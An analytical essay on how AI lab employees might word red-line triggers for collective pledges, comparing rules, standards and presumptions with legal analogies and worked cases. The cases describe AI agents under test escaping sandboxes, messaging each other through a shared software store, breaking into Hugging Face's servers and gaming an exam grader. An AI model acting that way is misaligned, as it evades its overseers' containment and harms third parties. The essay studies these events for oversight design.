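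The Board's four conditions were an honest belief in the danger, a walkout caused partly by that belief, objective evidence for it, and an immediate threat. In *TNS Inc v. National Labor Relations Board*, the judges upheld the Board's findings on belief and cause. The workers lost on objective evidence, and because "and" joined the conditions, that was enough to defeat them. (The court also objected to the Board's delays.)

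The Board pointed to letters in which regulators had cited the factory for breaking radiation rules. The company replied that the regulators could have closed the factory but had not, so the Board should presume it was safe. The court refused to presume this, but it found the evidence too weak. An inspection report from two months before the walkout described many areas that needed improvement but no crisis.

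A lab could make a similar argument whenever no government agency had intervened. Drafters would do better to name the evidence that counts, such as a published report in which an outside evaluator finds that a safeguard failed. They should also count it as evidence if a lab refuses to admit evaluators.

### Standards with listed factors

Drafters can also keep an open word and list the factors signatories should consider when applying it. For "recklessly", the factors might be the quality of outside testing, the strength of the safeguards, whether the lab can withdraw the model, the objections of safety staff, and the harm the model could do. American courts use similar lists to decide whether one trademark could be confused with another, but they have a reputation for being complicated and expensive to apply.

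Factors make it less likely that somebody will overlook a relevant fact. They don't tell signatories how to weigh one against another, so two people who agree about all five can still disagree about the result. Wilson notes that Judge Richard Posner once turned a list of factors into a formula. The factors concerned whether a court should grant an injunction before trial, and Posner's answer in 1986 was to grant it if

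P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. The formula settles the weights, but a judge still has to estimate all three quantities.

A pledge could settle the weights more simply by saying that a release is reckless if at least three of the five factors point that way. Suppose each signatory has a 55 percent chance of deciding that any one factor does. If the five judgments are independent, each signatory has about a 59 percent chance of finding at least three. The chance that at least 60 of 100 signatories judge the release reckless is then just under half, compared with 18 percent if each had a 55 percent chance of judging it reckless overall. Counting factors this way would push signatories toward whichever side was slightly ahead.

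The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because someone who trusts the managers is likely to judge all five factors in their favor. It would also work in the other direction if the chance of finding each factor were 45 percent, since only 41 percent of signatories would then find at least three.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Drafters can also make a standard more precise by attaching a number to it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

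The number makes "close" more definite, but applying it still requires a forecast, and people with different views about AI would forecast differently. The number also doesn't clarify the other open words. Someone who thinks a rival has met the condition in 2026 could point to Anthropic. Its best released model scored three points above OpenAI's in Anthropic's own comparison, and the company says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close to AGI, so nobody is getting there "before we do". It could also cite Jacob Coxon's complaint about both companies to argue that Anthropic isn't safety-conscious.

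Neither argument is decisive, and a more exact probability would not make either one decisive. OpenAI does not appear to have said that any rival has met the condition. A lab that must judge whether a competitor deserves its help has an obvious reason to find fault with that competitor.

It is not even clear whether the promise still stands. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the company's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside, and infers that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's restructuring, describes the original charter, including its commitment to "stop and assist", as still binding. Both could be right, since a new statement of principles need not repeal an old one. A pledge should specify who can change it and how, so that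 signatories do not have to infer from a later document whether they are still bound.

### How standards harden into rules

Drafters who start with an open trigger may hope that it will become more precise with use. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, gives the example of a theme park ride open to anyone "mature enough to ride". A family learns very little from that sign about who can ride. But suppose the operators turn away a twelve-year-old, admit a similar thirteen-year-old, and bar somebody for cutting in line. If those decisions bind whoever decides next, the standard has become something like a rule without any change to the sign.

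A pledge that takes effect only once can't build up a record of decisions to resign. Signatories can consider a release, decide that it wasn't reckless, and write down why, but then every decision on record would be one in which they stayed. It would be as if the theme park kept a list only of the children it had admitted. The list might show a thirteen-year-old, then a twelve-year-old, then an eleven-year-old, but it wouldn't show what age is too young.

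Before signing, the signatories judged a set of hypothetical releases. If they called some of them reckless, the organizers can use those as examples of releases that cross the red line.

Signatories could also limit how much past decisions count. Coenen writes about orders in which a higher court forbids lower courts to turn its standard into rules. In 2013, for example, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a Florida ruling that a drug-sniffing dog's alert could justify a car search only if police produced a set list of training and performance records. The Court rejected this "inflexible checklist" and told judges to consider all the circumstances. Signatories need to agree with each other more than they need that flexibility, so a complete ban on checklists would be a mistake. A narrower clause, under which a past decision to stay does not bind anyone, would prevent a series of small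 concessions from becoming the rule.

Coenen also points out that it is easier to make a standard more precise than to loosen a rule. The theme park can decide that line-cutters are immature without contradicting its sign. But if the sign requires riders to be five feet tall, the park can't admit a child of four feet eleven without breaking its own rule. Signatories could similarly add agreed examples to "recklessly" as they learn more, but they could not excuse a score of 84 percent in the same way.

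### Does open wording bring the disagreement back?

Critics of hybrids can object that signatories will disagree about "similar conduct" or "objective evidence" for the same reasons they disagree about "recklessly". A hybrid would then take longer to draft without preventing the disagreement.

How far this is true depends on the word that joins the precise and open parts of the trigger. Suppose that if the lab ever crosses the red line, there is a 70 percent chance that the precise part covers what it did. All the signatories agree when the precise part alone decides the matter, but when the open part decides it, the chance that 60 of the 100 agree is 18 percent, as before.

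| Trigger | Chance that at least 60 agree it has fired |
| --- | --- |
| Standard alone | 18% |
| Rule alone | 70% |
| Rule or standard | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.18 ≈ 75% |
| Rule and standard | 0.70 × 0.18 ≈ 13% |

The objection is correct when "and" joins the two parts, because signatories have to settle the open question every time and the pledge does worse than either part would alone. With "or", signatories disagree only about events that the precise part does not cover, and a rule alone would not have applied to those events. If the listed items make the residual clause a little clearer and raise each signatory's chance from 55 percent to 60, the total rises to about 86 percent.

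Joining conditions with "and" also prevented false alarms, so drafters who want few false alarms and wide agreement should join two precise conditions this way. The wording "scores above 80 percent and is available for anyone to download" excludes the release to the hospitals without anyone having to judge it.

When a pledge is triggered by either a listed event or reckless conduct in general, the general wording can still affect how signatories read the list. A signatory who would rather stay at the lab might argue that a listed release wasn't reckless, so the pledge wasn't meant to cover it. A court would reject that kind of argument about a legal rule, but signatories have no court. The drafters can at least state that each listed event is enough by itself to trigger the pledge, whatever anyone thinks of the lab's reasons.

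Disagreement over the open half can also do harm that the table leaves out. In 0.30 × 0.82 ≈ 25 percent of crossings, fewer than 60 signatories would think that the open half had been triggered. Some of them might resign anyway and achieve nothing, and the lab would learn how divided its staff were. Drafters could reduce this harm by attaching a different promise to each half, so that signatories resign over a listed event and make a public statement over a similar unlisted one. Forty people can make a statement without the other sixty, and they will still have their jobs if the lab later does something on the list.

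## What does one red line look like written each way?

Suppose employees want to act if their lab deploys a model without safeguards adequate for its dangers. The four drafts below are illustrations that nobody has adopted. Three use ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks.

| Form | Draft trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | The company recklessly uses or releases a model without adequate safeguards. |
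| Rule | The company releases a model that scores above 80 percent on ExploitBench. |
| Catalog | The company (a) releases a model that scores above 80 percent on ExploitBench, (b) keeps developing a model that has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, without the safeguards the framework requires, or (c) uses or releases a model in another way that creates a similar danger. |
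| Presumption with open rebuttal | The company uses or releases a model that scores above 80 percent on ExploitBench, unless it shows within 14 days that its safeguards fit the model's dangers. |

The rule covers only releases, while the presumption also covers use inside the company. Drafters can word a presumption more broadly because the company has a chance to explain the harmless uses.

### Five cases

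In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a hacking exam called ExploitGym in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. They left each other messages in a shared software store and exploited flaws in it to get online. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests.

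Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the exam would be scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve.

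METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models the report covered was low.

In the last documented case, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed the pause on August 18 and attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

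The other two cases are invented. In one, a company releases a model that scores 84 percent on ExploitBench, but only to the security teams of forty vetted hospitals, with filters that block attacks on anyone else's systems. In the other, a company uses a model that scores 91 percent for its own research and never releases it. Managers switch off its monitoring to save computing power, although safety staff have objected in writing. (The temptation is realistic, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.)

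| Case | Should it fire? | Standard | Rule | Catalog | Presumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably | Disputed | Does not fire | Disputed | Disputed |
| Understated risk report | No | Does not fire | Does not fire | Disputed | Does not fire |
| OpenAI's training pause | No | Does not fire | Does not fire | Disputed | Disputed |
| Harmless release to hospitals | No | Does not fire | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
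| Dangerous model used internally | Yes | Fires | Does not fire | Disputed | Fires |

The rule gives a clear answer in all five cases, but three of those answers are wrong. Only the harmless release triggers it. The standard looks best because it gives clear answers in four cases, and all four are correct.

That result deserves little weight. The same person wrote the drafts, chose the cases and filled in every cell of the table, already knowing how the documented events had turned out. No signatories took part. Several hundred employees could easily disagree about "recklessly" in cases that one reader found clear, so the standard's clear answers are the least reliable in the table. The rule's answers are probably more reliable, because anyone can check whether a company released a model.

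### Was the Hugging Face test reckless?

Under the standard, the dispute over Hugging Face is about the word "recklessly". A signatory who thought OpenAI had been reckless could point out that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting online. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and was running hacking tests again by July 8. It has since found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

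The danger was also foreseeable. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had warned that models able to bypass sandboxes could undermine the company's ability to manage all its other risks. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the research group Epoch AI had expected, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks, that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

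A signatory who disagreed could reply that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The company had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do, which is the purpose of such a test.

If "recklessly" means consciously disregarding a risk, the answer depends on what particular managers knew. The independent investigation can't establish what they knew, because its scope excluded the earlier escapes during training and OpenAI's own response.

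Drafters could delete "recklessly" and keep "without adequate safeguards". That would probably settle the case, since OpenAI has written that the attack "should never have occurred". OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. But without "recklessly", signatories would have to resign over honest mistakes.

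A more precise replacement would be "keeps running a model after staff report that it has escaped its restrictions". The reports from late May would probably have triggered it. Many trivial escapes might trigger it too, because models often look for shortcuts around the limits on a task.

### When has a model "reached" a threshold?

The word "reached" in clause (b) of the catalog causes a dispute in all three documented cases. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its Critical level in hacking, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help.

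Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it "looks awfully like" the model that attacked Hugging Face met the definition, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought it did on a plain reading, but he noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute because the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

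Even if signatories settled that point, they could still disagree about another. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Signatories would have to decide whether the agents' strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was hardened.

The same word makes the training pause hard to classify. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the definition, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A signatory could date the crossing to either announcement, or to whenever Astra first had the ability. METR thought the models in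 use at Anthropic in mid-July had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic believed they had not crossed.

Replacing "has reached" with "that the company has designated as reaching" would settle clause (b) in all three cases. None would trigger it in the period described, since Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical. But a company could then avoid the trigger by delaying its announcement. Drafters could give the decision to an outside evaluator instead, but the evaluator would have to answer yes or no. An answer like METR's "plausible" would still leave signatories unsure whether the clause had been triggered.

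### Missing scores and short deadlines

The presumption depends on an ExploitBench score, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the research model that led the attack, so signatories could dispute whether the presumption applied. Drafters can fix this by treating a missing score as above the limit, although that would also cover many harmless research models.

Choosing another test might not have helped. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so the most any of them could have scored was

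(898 − 198) / 898 ≈ 78 percent

A score earned without cheating would therefore have been below 80. But during the attack, agents worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained the answers, so a model could have scored above 80 by cheating. The drafters could settle which score applies by specifying that only honest solutions count, but then the presumption would probably not have covered a model that had just hacked another company.

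The 14-day limit also causes trouble. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21 and published its full account on August 26, the same day the independent investigators published their report. The period would have ended on August 4, when the investigators had finished only the first of their three visits. Signatories would have had to judge OpenAI's rebuttal without either report. Drafters could let the period run until outside investigators publish their report, with a maximum of perhaps 60 days so that the company cannot delay indefinitely.

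### "Fit" and "similar"

The presumption clearly applies to Astra, which scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, although OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. The dispute is over whether its safeguards "fit the model's dangers". In August OpenAI could have pointed to stronger isolation, wider monitoring and the work it had put on hold. Some signatories would have accepted this, but others would have asked why any work on Astra was continuing.

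Listing the permitted grounds for rebuttal would settle most of that. One ground could be that the company monitors every run in which the model can use tools, and pauses a run if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is close to what OpenAI adopted after the attack. But the list would have to change as models found new ways around the safeguards on it.

Clause (a) of the catalog mentions only releases, so the dispute over the model used internally is about whether it poses a "similar danger" under clause (c). Adding "inside or outside the company" would settle the dispute.

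It is risky for drafters to exempt safety testing from a trigger that covers internal use. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test that OpenAI was running to decide what safeguards its models needed, so a trigger with that exemption would not have covered it.

With hindsight, the simplest way to cover the Hugging Face incident is to add an event to the catalog: "One of the company's models enters another organization's computer systems without permission." Employees could apply this line without a score or a judgment about managers. The victim can also report the event, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. But the line is crossed only after the damage has begun. Anthropic would also have crossed it, because its models broke into real systems during security tests, and fewer employees might have thought those incidents worth a resignation.

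### Which form suits which red line

The purpose behind the four drafts combines several kinds of red line. Separating them will often work better, because each kind suits different wording.

| Kind of red line | Form that does best | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken promise | Rule that quotes a dated promise | It is only as clear as the promise |
| Changed policy | Rule that names the passage the company must keep | It also fires on improvements |
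| Dangerous capability | Presumption with an expiry date and listed grounds for rebuttal | Somebody has to keep replacing the test |
| Negligence or bad faith | Standard that requires objective evidence | Signatories may still disagree |

These matches are judgments based on a few cases. Drafters with a better test or a clearer promise to quote might reasonably choose differently.

A red line against breaking a promise is the easiest to write precisely, because the lab has already put the promise in writing. One version might be "The company trains a model that it has designated Critical before publishing the safeguards that version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires." Signatories could check this against two public documents.

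But published promises can be unclear. In February, according to Nolan, safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards against its GPT-5.3-Codex model deceiving its developers or working against them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when strong hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown.

Both sides can cite the framework. Its description of the risk uses the phrase "in conjunction with", but its separate list of safeguards requires these protections for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. A pledge that referred only to "the safeguards the framework requires" would have been open to the same dispute. Its drafters could have avoided this by quoting the entry from the list and stating that no other passage limits it.

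A lab can also rewrite a promise when it starts to matter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, just as it was deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise judged the company's models against a research threshold that Anthropic had updated since the previous report.

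Employees could use the trigger "The company removes its promise to halt development at the Critical level." They could check it on the day a new version of the company's policy came out. The trigger would be met even if the company replaced the promise with a stronger one, so it suits a pledge to make a public statement better than a pledge to resign.

A red line on dangerous capabilities needs a way to measure them, and the measure will go out of date. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws, but that makes each flaw worth five percentage points. If the limit were 80 percent, exploiting 17 flaws instead of 16 would trigger the pledge, although the difference could easily be luck. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's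 best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated.

A presumption can't prevent this, but it makes an outdated threshold less harmful. If every new model passes the test, the lab can still show that its safeguards work, and nobody has to resign over a threshold that no longer means much. The table shows the same advantage, since the presumption clearly excused the release to hospitals and clearly covered the unmonitored internal model.

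Thresholds based on the speed of progress avoid the problem of a maximum score, but labs set them at very different levels. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is about enough to meet Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's. A pledge across several labs would need to set its own figure.

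Negligence is the hardest to write precisely, because signatories care about why something happened as well as what happened. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's filters for bioweapons questions were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The trigger "leaves a required filter off for more than 30 days" would cover this exactly. But Anthropic didn't know about the gap, and disclosed it after finding it. Some employees would call that careless, and others would see an honest mistake. If the trigger required staff to resign, managers would have a reason not to look for other gaps.

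Bad faith raises the same difficulty. Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was below 2, and Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. But the statement matched the company's private central estimate, so a rule against false statements would probably not cover it. A trigger that used the word "misleads" might cover it, but signatories would have to decide whether the company had chosen its words to hide something.

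Drafters can narrow that argument by requiring a published finding from an outside evaluator with access to the private evidence. METR's review would have met that requirement, but employees would still have had to decide whether a report that correctly describes the risk as low can mislead the public. Few people would give up a career over that question, though many might sign a letter asking the company to correct the report.
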